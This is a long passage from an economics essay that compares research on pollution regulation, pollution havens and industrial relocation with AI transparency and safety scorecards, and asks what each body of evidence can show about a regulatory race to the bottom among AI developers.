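The adjustment changed states' rankings considerably. New Jersey ranked 20th for average costs between 1977 and 1994, but fell to 34th once Levinson accounted for its polluting industries. Oregon, with cleaner industries, rose from 24th to 12th. The coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average, fell from 0.65 to 0.37 after the adjustment, so much of the apparent difference in strictness had come from what each state produced.

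States also became more alike over the period. The coefficient for the adjusted index fell from 0.44 in 1977 to 0.29 in 1994. This convergence does not establish that there was a race to the bottom, because the index cannot distinguish a race from a general tightening of rules. It compares each state with the national average for the same year, so if every state had relaxed its rules by the same proportion, no state's index would have moved. Levinson mentions a common conjecture that federal regulators were pushing states together, which has nothing to do with competition for factories.

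The index was negatively correlated with all five of the environmental ratings Levinson examined, with coefficients between −0.19 and −0.37. Manufacturers in highly rated states tended, if anything, to spend less than expected for their industries. Some of the ratings rewarded a clean environment, although the dirtiest places often have the toughest rules. Others counted votes on national laws, or programs such as curbside recycling that have little to do with factories. The ratings agreed well with one another, so agreement among several scorecards is weak evidence that any of them measures how strict regulation is.

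Levinson's index also has flaws. Rhode Island jumped from 42nd in 1986 to 4th in 1988, which he attributes to noise in the data rather than a change in policy. A second index, which he built from confidential plant-level records, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the adjusted index for the same year. The negative correlations therefore show that costs and ratings measure different things, but not that the cost index measures strictness well.

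The index's main advantage is that it applies one method over many years. When Levinson compared states with one another, those with higher index values had more foreign investment in manufacturing. When he used changes within each state over time, the relationship disappeared. AI scorecards have existed only since 2023, and their methods have already changed.

### Why the average AI score fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their general-purpose AI models, from training data to effects on society. A team from several American universities produces it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report the latest results in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

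| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers compiled the other six |

Stanford HAI, one of the institutes involved, announced the latest scores in an article titled *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But an average can fall even if no company's score does. Suppose three developers score 80, 70 and 60, for an average of 70. Each then improves by 2 points, and two newcomers enter at 30. The five scores are now 82, 72, 62, 30 and 30, and the average has fallen to 55.2.

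Something similar happened in the Transparency Index. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so comparing only those nine separates changes in their scores from changes in the list of companies.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine returning companies in 2024 | 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

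The returning companies accounted for only about 6 points of the 17-point fall. The five companies that dropped out had scored above the average, so their departure lowered the average by about 3 points. The other 8 points came from four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

Even the 6 points may not represent a loss of transparency, because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same between the two editions, while 55 were entirely new and some of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

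A company's score also depends on who supplies the information. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things that outsiders couldn't find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores. But companies that write reports also seem to be more open in general. On six indicators that depend on publicly available material, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to write reports in 2024 and only 30 percent in 2025. The drop could be a sign of declining openness, though the list of companies it contacted also changed.

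Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 it disclosed no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had earlier disclosed both the type and number of chips it used, but disclosed only the type for its newer model. These comparisons are better evidence of a retreat than the average, because each covers the same company and the same subject.

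They still do not establish a race. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, but IBM's rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, so any race did not include every developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each lost between 2 and 29 points and ended up fairly close together, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one. That explanation is closer to Magnuson's race to the middle than to a race to the bottom.

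### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades a wider range of practices. The first edition of its index, in late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, according to *AI Safety Alert*, an article from the United Nations University. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and each company's overall score is its average across those areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

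| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not included | F | 0.33 |

The average score in July 2026 was 1.27, or 1.39 without Mistral, the only newcomer. The eight returning companies did worse than before. If the grade boundaries were the same in both editions, their earlier letter grades imply an average between 1.41 and about 1.74, so their average fell by between 0.02 and about 0.35 points. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. DeepSeek fell further, from at least 1.0 to 0.47.

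The method changed less than the Transparency Index's did, with 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. The two new indicators cover serious safety incidents and military use of AI. Several companies that had banned military uses gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Because the military indicator is new, steps they took before December 2025 could lower their grades for the first time in July 2026. The panel also had one new reviewer. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and participation is one of the indicators. The institute publishes neither the reviewers' individual grades nor fixed weights for the indicators, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each change affected the grades.

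### The four obstacles in AI scorecards

Multidimensionality is easy to see in both scorecards. In the latest safety index, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Its overall grade of C+ describes neither very well. In the Transparency Index, disclosing how much water a company used in training is worth as much as disclosing the level of risk at which it would withhold a model. A company that started disclosing the first and stopped disclosing the second would keep the same score.

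A company's market position and its safety practices can affect each other, a problem called simultaneity. The three companies with the highest safety grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are also among the leading developers. They can afford more testing, and their models may need it more. Better practices may also help them win cautious customers. Comparing companies at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. Counting reported dangers would not help much either, because a developer that tests thoroughly will discover problems that a careless one misses.

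The nearest equivalent of industrial composition is the kind of customer a developer serves. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A version of Levinson's adjustment divides each company's score by the average for its type. Amazon sells its models to businesses, so its 39 points become a ratio of 0.57. Anthropic serves both markets, so its 46 points become 1.52. Amazon drops from sixth to twelfth among the 13 companies. These groups are tiny, and the adjustment is harder to justify here than for pollution. A pulp mill needs more pollution control than an envelope maker, but a company that also serves consumers does not obviously have less to disclose.

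Capital vintage is a problem because the Transparency Index assesses only one flagship model from each company. Mistral's flagship in the 2024 edition was Mistral 7B, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone could download. In 2025 it was Medium 3, whose weights are not public. Part of Mistral's lower score therefore reflects a different kind of product. Older models can also stay in use long after a company releases a new flagship, and the index does not show whether the company still monitors them or fixes their faults.

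Rankings are even worse for detecting a race. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the safety index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but no ranking would have changed if all the companies had weakened their practices equally. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, which should avoid this problem, but reviewers may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous. A company that changed nothing could then receive a lower grade, and readers could not tell from the grade alone whether the company had weakened its practices or only failed to improve them.

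Both scorecards also depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk without managing it. Almost none of those companies publicly acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

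The Future of Life Institute's safety index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain dangers. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. This may be the index's most useful finding for research on races. It covers only one part of each company's policy, but it does not depend on scores, so it cannot result from new entrants, new questions or reviewers' weights. Researchers can also date each revision and check what rivals had done beforehand.

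## Trade and investment statistics

If strict rules drive polluting production abroad, a country that tightens its rules should import more of the goods that are expensive to make cleanly. Economists call this the pollution haven effect, and many have looked for it in trade statistics. These statistics are evidence about only one of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race to the bottom, that firms move in response to regulation.

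The pollution haven hypothesis is a stronger claim: freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with lax rules. If the United States tightens its rules for steelmakers and Mexican mills gain a little of the American market as a result, that is a pollution haven effect. But the United States might still export more steel to Mexico than it imports, because its mills have better machinery, and then the hypothesis would fail. So a study can refute the hypothesis without showing that the effect is absent.

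### The missing effect

In roughly the two decades after 1970, Americans spent more than $1 trillion reducing pollution from industry and commerce. Later in that period, U.S. trade went from rough balance to a chronic deficit. Many people suspected a connection. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) surveyed more than a hundred studies that might be relevant.

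A trade deficit has many causes, so researchers usually compared industries within one country. They tested whether net imports (imports minus exports) were higher in industries where companies spent more on pollution control. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger ran such a test during the debate over NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Fear that American companies would move to Mexico for its laxer rules had become a major obstacle to ratifying the agreement.

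Grossman and Krueger used 1987 data on three outcomes: all American imports from Mexico, imports of goods that American companies had sent there for assembly, and activity in the maquiladoras, factories that could import their inputs duty-free if they exported most of what they made. In each case, an industry's need for labor mattered a great deal, but its pollution control costs made only a small and statistically insignificant difference. Levinson and Taylor (2008) point out in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that some versions of the test even showed fewer imports in the industries with the highest costs, the opposite of what the pollution haven effect predicts.

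An average of this kind can hide companies that did relocate. In 1991 a US government survey suggested that several furniture makers had left California for Mexico after the state tightened its rules on paints and solvents.

Other early results were just as hard to interpret. Joseph Kalt compared changes across 78 industries between 1967 and 1977 and found no significant link between compliance costs and net exports. When he looked only at manufacturers, the expected link appeared. It grew stronger when he left out the chemical industry, even though chemical companies had some of the highest compliance costs. James Tobey compared 23 countries using a rating of how strict their environmental policies were and found no significant effect on exports in any of the five polluting industries he examined.

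Long-run shifts in trade looked more like a pollution haven effect. Between 1965 and 1988, North America's share of world trade in polluting goods fell from 21 to 14 percent, while Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4 to 8.4 percent. But industrialized countries still exported most of these goods, and developing countries usually build more heavy industry as they grow, regardless of other countries' rules. American investment data also showed little sign of polluting industries moving abroad to avoid regulation. The chemical and mineral industries' share of manufacturers' foreign investment rose only from 25.7 to 26.5 percent between 1973 and 1985.

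Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the estimated effects were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to how researchers set up the test. They suggested several reasons. The data on strictness were poor. Complying with federal environmental rules accounted for only about 2 percent of American industry's costs on average, so differences in wages or energy prices could easily outweigh it. Other rich countries had rules nearly as strict as the American ones. Multinational companies were reluctant to build dirtier plants in poorer countries than they built at home, especially after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Local companies in poorer countries often installed more pollution control than the law required.

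Their survey also contains a warning relevant to AI. Most of the studies measured regulation by spending on pollution control or by limits on emissions. If delay and litigation are the main deterrents to companies, such studies will miss the effect unless the two kinds of burden are correlated. Only two of the studies accounted for differences in this wider "regulatory climate".

### The Porter hypothesis

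Another possible explanation for the wrong signs was that regulation helps exporters. The business scholar Michael Porter (not the Gareth Porter who wrote about standards "stuck at the bottom") argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis, and people have used the name for several claims of very different strength.

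The mildest version, that rules benefit some companies, is hardly controversial. Limits on sulfur dioxide help companies that sell equipment to remove it. Rules can also help some regulated companies at the expense of others. When Congress set fuel-economy standards in 1975, for instance, Chrysler may have gained on General Motors and Ford because it sold smaller cars. The strong version is that an entire country gains, because companies that have to rethink their production to meet a new rule find savings they had overlooked, and these may exceed the cost of compliance.

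Economists have mostly been skeptical of the strong version, since it requires companies to keep missing profitable improvements until a regulator forces them to look. Jaffe and colleagues add that searching for these improvements is itself expensive. A company that finds a saving while searching for cleaner methods will appear to have been wasteful before, but its managers might have found a larger saving by spending that time on something else.

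The evidence gives little support to the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that stricter environmental rules make firms more competitive. Anthony Barbera and Virginia McConnell found that stricter rules lowered ordinary capital and operating costs in two of the five industries they studied, but by less than the direct cost of complying. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that when industries spent more on compliance, they also spent more on research but did not obtain more patents. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2011), a later study of tens of thousands of American plants, found that among polluting plants that stayed open, those in counties under stricter air rules were about 2.6 percent less productive.

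A developer might similarly discover that safety tests make its AI models more reliable and easier to sell. If so, a comparison of developers would find that those with the strictest tests also had the most customers. The pollution research suggests that this pattern could also have another explanation, so it would not be enough to show that safety carries no competitive disadvantage. The wrong signs in that research turned out to have a more mundane cause than the one Porter proposed.

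### Small costs and immobile factories

In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003) tested three explanations for the missing effect. All three start from the idea that an effect can be strong for a few industries or trading partners but hard to see in an average over all of them. They used a fixed-effects analysis of data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992.

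The main results are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.2 means that when an industry's abatement costs rise by 1 percent, its net imports rise by 0.2 percent. For trade with all countries, the elasticity was about 0.04 and statistically insignificant. At that elasticity, a 20 percent increase in abatement costs would raise net imports by less than 1 percent.

The first explanation was that most trade takes place between rich countries with similar rules. Ederington and colleagues therefore split America's trading partners into OECD members and non-members. For non-members, the elasticity was about 0.2, five times as high, and statistically significant. For members, they found no significant effect. But when they sorted countries by a rating of environmental strictness instead, the estimate for lax countries was less than half as large and no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.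 That version left out 43 countries that had no rating.

The second explanation was that some industries cannot easily move, because their products are expensive to ship, their plants are expensive to build, or their companies gain from being near one another. Cement makers, for example, have high shipping and plant costs, while book publishers have low plant costs.

| Industry | Elasticity of net imports to abatement costs |
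|---|---|
| In the least mobile fifth on all three measures | 0.04 |
| Median on all three measures | 0.2 |
| In the most mobile fifth on all three measures | 0.32 |

Plant costs accounted for most of the difference. When the economists tested all three measures together, only the plant-cost measure remained statistically significant.

The third and most popular explanation was that pollution control costs too little to matter. Abatement costs averaged only about 1 percent of what an industry spent on materials. If small costs explained the missing effect, industries with high abatement costs should have responded more strongly when those costs rose. Ederington and colleagues found that they responded, if anything, more weakly, apparently because the dirtiest industries were also among the least mobile. Once the economists accounted for mobility, the difference almost disappeared.

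This finding also weakens the case that the odd early results support Porter. Steel or cement companies may stay put when rules tighten because they have nowhere better to go, rather than because they have become more efficient.

### Three biases

Levinson and Taylor asked whether the data could hide a pollution haven effect. They studied American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. Over that period, the average sector's abatement costs roughly doubled as a share of value added (the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials it buys).

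Simple comparisons suggested, oddly, that the United States imported dirty goods from Canada, where rules were strict, and clean goods from Mexico, where they were lax. The 20 sectors with the highest pollution abatement costs spent 4.8 percent of value added on abatement, compared with 0.12 percent for the 20 with the lowest. Americans bought relatively more from Canada in the high-cost group and, if anything, more from Mexico in the low-cost group.

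The likely reason is an unobserved difference between industries, the first of the three biases. Canada had forests and minerals, which suited polluting industries such as pulp and metals. Mexico had cheap labor, which suited cleaner work such as assembly. Neither advantage has much to do with environmental rules, but both affect trade. Fixed effects remove much of this bias because Canada's forests were there throughout the period. Levinson and Taylor compared changes between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports from both countries grew faster in sectors whose costs had risen faster, although the result for Mexico was only marginally significant.

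The second bias comes from changes in foreign rules, which the researchers could not observe. Suppose Mexico tightens its rules for paint factories and some paint production returns to the United States. Paint is dirtier than the rest of the American chemical sector, so the sector's average abatement cost rises while its imports fall, even though no American rule has changed. Fixed effects don't remove this bias, because the Mexican rule changed during the period.

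Aggregation causes the third bias, because the mix of industries within a sector can change when rules do. A sector of three equally sized industries that spend 1, 2 and 9 percent of value added on abatement has an average of 4 percent. If new rules raise each industry's cost by half and the dirtiest industry moves abroad, the average falls to 2.25 percent, even though the rules are stricter.

| | Before the new rules | After, if all three stay | After, if the dirtiest leaves |
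|---|---|---|---|
| Clean industry | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Middling industry | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Dirty industry | 9% | 13.5% | gone |
| **Average** | **4%** | **6%** | **2.25%** |

Complying with the rules now costs 50 percent more for everyone they cover, but the measured average cost has fallen from 4 to 2.25 percent. Imports have also jumped, because Americans now buy the dirty industry's products from abroad. Anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that lower costs had led to more imports, when in fact higher costs had.

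Something like this probably happened in the United States. Levinson and Taylor recalculated abatement costs for 1974 to 1994 as if the mix of industries had never changed. The recalculated costs were higher than the published figures because manufacturing had shifted toward cleaner industries. Using finer industry categories made the gap larger.

Levinson and Taylor acknowledge that the bias can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose there are no new rules, but wages fall abroad and the clean industry in the example leaves. The average rises from 4 to 5.5 percent, and imports rise too, so the data appear to show a pollution haven effect that does not exist. This is a serious possibility because Ederington and colleagues found that dirty industries are often the ones that stay.

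### An instrument built from the map

Levinson and Taylor needed an instrumental variable for abatement costs to deal with the second and third biases. They based it on where industries are located within the United States. States set much of American environmental policy, and different industries cluster in different states. If shoe factories are in a state where steel and chemical plants are expanding, the state may respond to the extra pollution with stricter rules for all industries, which would raise the shoe factories' costs for reasons unrelated to the shoe industry.

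For each industry *i* in year *t*, the instrument is

*Z*ᵢₜ = Σ(*w*ᵢₛ × *q*ₛₜ).

Here *q*ₛₜ is some characteristic of state *s* in that year, such as the amount of sulfur dioxide that other industries emit there, and *w*ᵢₛ is the share of industry *i* that was located in the state in 1977. If an industry was split 70/30 between two states in 1977, and other industries' emissions rise from 100 to 120 in the first state and stay at 100 in the second, the instrument rises from 100 to 114. Keeping the 1977 shares prevents companies' later moves from affecting the weights. Levinson and Taylor built 14 such instruments from different pollutants and one from state incomes, since richer residents tend to demand cleaner air.

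They then used the instruments to predict each industry's abatement costs and tested whether net imports followed the predicted costs. The table gives the results, with dollar amounts at 1982 prices.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Change in net imports for a 1% rise in abatement costs, fixed effects only | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| The same, with the instruments | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Predicted rise in the average industry's net imports, fixed effects only | $6 million | $53 million |
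| The same, with the instruments | $14 million | $79 million |
| Actual growth in the average industry's two-way trade | $154 million | $601 million |

Levinson and Taylor calculated the percentages relative to an industry's total imports or exports, because net imports are often so close to zero that even a trivial change is an enormous percentage. In the estimates that use instruments, higher abatement costs explain an amount equal to roughly a tenth of the growth in trade. For the 20 industries whose costs had risen most, the predicted increase was $82 million for Mexico and $453 million for Canada, well over half of the growth in their trade. Levinson and Taylor caution that an estimate for the average industry may not be accurate for these extreme cases.

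The method depends on each industry being too small to influence the rules it faces. If a steel boom led a state to relax its rules for steelmakers, the instrument would partly reflect the steel trade it was supposed to explain. Levinson and Taylor tested this by leaving out every state where an industry made up more than 3 percent of the economy. This roughly doubled the estimate for Mexico and raised the one for Canada by about 60 percent, so large industries do not seem to be creating the effect. Companies might also move toward a border to trade, and the states there might tighten their rules in response, so the main estimates leave out the states that border the country in question.

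Other problems are harder to dismiss. The instruments fail the Sargan test, which checks whether different instruments give compatible answers. This suggests that at least one of them affects trade other than through abatement costs, or that the effect of those costs differs between industries. For Mexico, the instruments also predict abatement costs rather weakly. The argument requires costs to grow faster in industries whose neighbors polluted more, but for most of the pollution measures they grew more slowly. The instruments are so highly correlated that their individual signs may mean little, but this result still makes the story about the shoe factories less convincing.

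Millimet and Roy (2011) also object, in *Three New Empirical Tests of the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, that companies often locate near suppliers or rivals for reasons researchers cannot fully measure. Those reasons may affect both where an industry locates and how it trades.

The direction of Levinson and Taylor's result is more reliable than its size. They tried many versions of the instruments, including dropping the pollutants one at a time, and each version gave a larger effect than fixed effects alone. But the estimates varied by a factor of nearly four for Mexico and three for Canada. The large effect for Canada is also hard to reconcile with Ederington and colleagues' finding that costs did not significantly affect trade with OECD countries as a group. Canada may be unusual because it borders the United States and has many polluting industries.

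### Foreign investment and recent studies

Trade figures can miss a company that builds a plant abroad to serve customers there. Millimet and Roy therefore studied foreign companies' investment in 48 American states between 1977 and 1994. They used three statistical methods that rest on different assumptions, rather than the usual kind of instrumental variable. One method assumes that certain features of a state affect clean and polluting industries equally. They consistently found that stricter rules reduced foreign investment in polluting industries, and that the effect was larger once they allowed for endogeneity.

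They also tested whether a state's investment depended on how strict its neighbors were, and found no clear sign that it did. This result bears more directly on a race to the bottom than most in this literature, because a state that loses no investment when its neighbor relaxes a rule has little reason to relax its own. But the estimates were imprecise, so they don't rule out a moderate effect.

The form of investment also matters. A company can enter a country by building a new plant, which economists call greenfield investment, or by buying an existing business. In *Do Stringent Environmental Policies Deter FDI*, Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) used data on German companies and found that stricter rules reduced greenfield projects in polluting industries but had a much smaller effect on takeovers. A study that added the two together would have understated how much the rules discouraged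 new plants.

Recent work covers more countries but hasn't settled the question. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, examined investment between pairs of countries from 2003 to 2018 using a gravity model, which predicts the flow between two countries mainly from their size and the distance between them. They found no consistent pollution haven effect in total investment. Stricter rules in a company's home country were associated with more takeovers abroad but had no significant effect on greenfield projects.

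The results changed when industries were separated by how much they polluted. In dirty industries, tighter rules in rich countries were associated with more takeovers and more greenfield investment in low- and middle-income countries, as the pollution haven hypothesis predicts. In clean industries, companies from stricter countries built more new plants abroad, which suggests that strict rules had not held them back. An earlier OECD paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains*, found a similar split in trade. Strict rules had no significant effect on a country's manufacturing exports overall, but they were associated with a disadvantage in dirty industries and an advantage in clean ones.

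*Pollution havens or competitive advantage* (Saleem and Gozgor, 2025) tested the pollution haven hypothesis on detailed data for South Asia's trade with rich countries and rejected it, using several methods, including instrumental variables. South Asia has expanded some of its polluting exports, as the hypothesis would predict given the wide gap in environmental strictness. But in a 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Saleem and Gozgor attribute much of this growth to other causes, such as rising demand and improvements in South Asian industry.

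Leakage is the shift of regulated activity to places without the rule. Saleem and Gozgor also describe forms of it in which no factory moves. A steel company that faces stricter rules may postpone an investment or produce less at home, and its customers may buy foreign machinery that contains steel. A count of relocated mills would miss these changes.

### What could move in AI

The three measures of mobility that Ederington and colleagues used give mixed results for AI. Shipping costs are close to zero, since a model can answer questions from customers on another continent, so by this measure AI is more mobile than any factory. Plant costs make AI less mobile, because a data center is expensive and a company can't move the building or the power supply it has secured. Chips are easier to ship than buildings, but export controls limit where companies can send them. Staff can move, but many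 researchers want to live near other employers in the field, and some would need visas.

Investment is probably the most mobile of all, since a fund that dislikes one country's safety rules can buy shares in a developer elsewhere the same day. Companies are still building data centers quickly, so a new rule could influence where they put the next one even if it never moved an existing one. Research on greenfield investment suggests looking first for an effect on the location of new data centers.

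Companies can also move their computing abroad without moving chips or staff. Before November 2026, Chinese AI companies used advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, so they did not have to import chips that US export controls kept out of China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this overseas access entirely.

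This is good evidence that the use of computing power can cross borders on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about safety rules. The Chinese companies were avoiding a restriction on the chips themselves, and without those chips they would have fallen behind. A developer that trained its model abroad to save a few weeks of testing would gain far less, and might gain nothing if the rule applied to every model sold in a country, no matter who developed it or where it was trained. Pollution rules are easier to escape by moving production because they usually apply to the factory.

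In the Chinese case, chip import statistics would not have captured the rented computing, because the chips never entered the country. It might have appeared among imports of computer services, mixed with a great deal of ordinary business software.

Economists studying pollution could compare industries' mobility with their abatement costs, but AI has no counterpart to the Census Bureau's abatement survey, and developers do not publish comparable accounts of what they spend on safety. Even a known cost could mislead. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on training a model and $2 million on testing it. The tests would cost 2 percent as much as the training, a share similar to what American industry spent on environmental compliance. That figure would leave out any delay from testing, which in Gan's model lowers a developer's chance of beating its rivals, so an economist who relied on the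 figure alone might miss an effect on competition.

The few public figures for delay are in weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. Its successor came out in mid-November. Both delays were voluntary, and both companies were among the leaders, which may have been better able to wait. A developer that felt unable to wait would probably not announce that it had decided against a delay.

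The aggregation bias would also affect spending data. Suppose a country requires costly tests for the most dangerous models, and developers respond by not offering those models there. Average spending on tests per model sold in that country could fall after the rule became stricter, just as abatement costs fell in the three-industry example. A researcher would need to follow the same models over time and record which ones developers never offered in that country.

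An instrument like Levinson and Taylor's would be even harder to build for AI. They had about 130 sectors, 48 states and a decade of data, and could argue that most industries were too small to affect the rules they faced. Only a dozen or so companies develop the most capable models, and many AI safety rules exist because of them. A law written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind is not an outside influence on those companies, as a steel boom might be on a shoemaker.

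## Natural experiments with sudden rule changes

A natural experiment is an event, not arranged by researchers, that divides similar companies or places into groups almost as an experimenter would. A new law can do this if it applies to some factories but not to comparable ones elsewhere. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences and have less need for an elaborate instrument like the one Levinson and Taylor built.

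A law that applies everywhere is much harder to study. Legal Planet's *Jobs and Environmental Regulation* (2022) points out that the US Clean Air Act as a whole has no obvious control group because it covered the entire country. But some of the act's strictest provisions applied only in counties with dirty air, which gave economists some of their best evidence of how industry responds to pollution rules.

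### Clean air, county by county

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits for four pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulfur dioxide and particulates (airborne dust and soot). Counties that exceeded a limit were in "nonattainment" for that pollutant, and polluters there faced stricter rules. A company that wanted to build or expand a large plant in one of these counties had to install state-of-the-art pollution controls. From 1977 it also had to get another source in the same county to cut emissions by more than the project would add. In counties that met the limits, large new plants could use cheaper equipment, and existing plants faced almost no regulation.

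Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, matched each county's status with 1.75 million plant records from five censuses of manufacturers between 1967 and 1987. He could compare strict counties with lax ones, and the same plant before and after its county changed status. He could also compare polluting and clean plants within one county, because the rules applied only to plants that emitted the relevant pollutant. This last comparison matters for places like Pittsburgh, whose county was in nonattainment for all four pollutants when factories of all kinds cut back in the recession of 1980–82. Without the clean plants as a comparison, a researcher would have attributed the recession's effects to the rules.

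The table shows how these comparisons fit together, with invented figures for the change in employment.

| | Polluting plants | Clean plants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict county | −12% | −5% | −7 points |
| Lax county | −4% | −3% | −1 point |

The estimated effect of the rules is the gap between the two differences, a loss of 6 points. Subtracting the figure for clean plants removes the effect of anything that affected the whole county, such as a local recession, and subtracting the figure for the lax county does the same for anything that affected polluting industries everywhere, such as an oil shock.

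Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) in polluting industries, relative to other counties. The job losses amounted to 3.4 percent of American manufacturing employment. The 95 percent confidence interval for jobs runs from about 118,000 to 1,065,000, and the intervals for capital and output include zero. The ozone rules accounted for most of the lost jobs, and the sulfur dioxide rules had almost no effect on employment.

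A county's status was not random. A county where factories have just expanded is likely to have dirty air, and its growth may then slow even without new rules. Greenstone's estimates hardly changed when he allowed for earlier growth. He also points out that wind can carry pollution hundreds of miles, so some counties exceeded the limits because of the weather rather than local factories.

### When the comparison group gains

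Greenstone also could not correct for double counting. When a company moves a plant from a strict county to a lax one, his comparison counts the move twice. If all the lost activity had moved to lax counties, his estimate would be twice the true loss in the strict counties, and the country would have lost nothing overall. He doubted that relocation explained the whole effect, because steel and paper mills are expensive to move and a lax county could become strict later.

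Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied the same law in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, using data that let them follow each company's other plants. They focused on the particulate limit, which 274 counties had exceeded in the early 1970s, and on heavily polluting industries such as paper, cement and steel. Between 1967 and 1987, employment at plants in those counties fell by 26 percent relative to unregulated plants, and sales fell by 30 percent.

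The losses built up slowly. An existing plant could often keep running under the new rules, but expanding it was difficult. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a loss of more than 200,000 jobs, about four times as many as Greenstone attributed to the particulate rules. The gap exists partly because Curtis and colleagues treated a county as regulated for the whole period, while Greenstone let its status change when its air improved.

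Some of the activity went to the same companies' plants elsewhere. Among plants owned by multi-plant companies, those in regulated counties were 15 percentage points more likely to close by 1987. Companies whose only plant was in a regulated county were no more likely to close it. For every additional 10 percentage points of a company's workforce in regulated counties, employment at its unregulated plants was about 4 percent higher in 1982 and sales were about 7 percent higher.

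Curtis and colleagues had tried to keep this movement out of their main comparison by excluding unregulated plants whose owners also had regulated plants in the same industry. That solves only part of the problem, because independent plants in unregulated counties can also gain customers when regulated competitors raise their prices. So they built a model of trade between American regions to estimate how much the unregulated places had gained. In the model, about 60 percent of the relative fall in employment comes from contraction in regulated places and about 40 percent from growth in unregulated ones.

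If the relative fall is 25 percent, this means that employment fell by about 15 points in regulated counties and rose by about 10 points elsewhere. The next table applies those figures to an imaginary industry with 3,000 workers, two-thirds of them in regulated counties, which is roughly the share in the data.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated counties | 2,000 | 1,700 | −15% |
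| Unregulated counties | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Whole industry | 3,000 | 2,800 | −7% |

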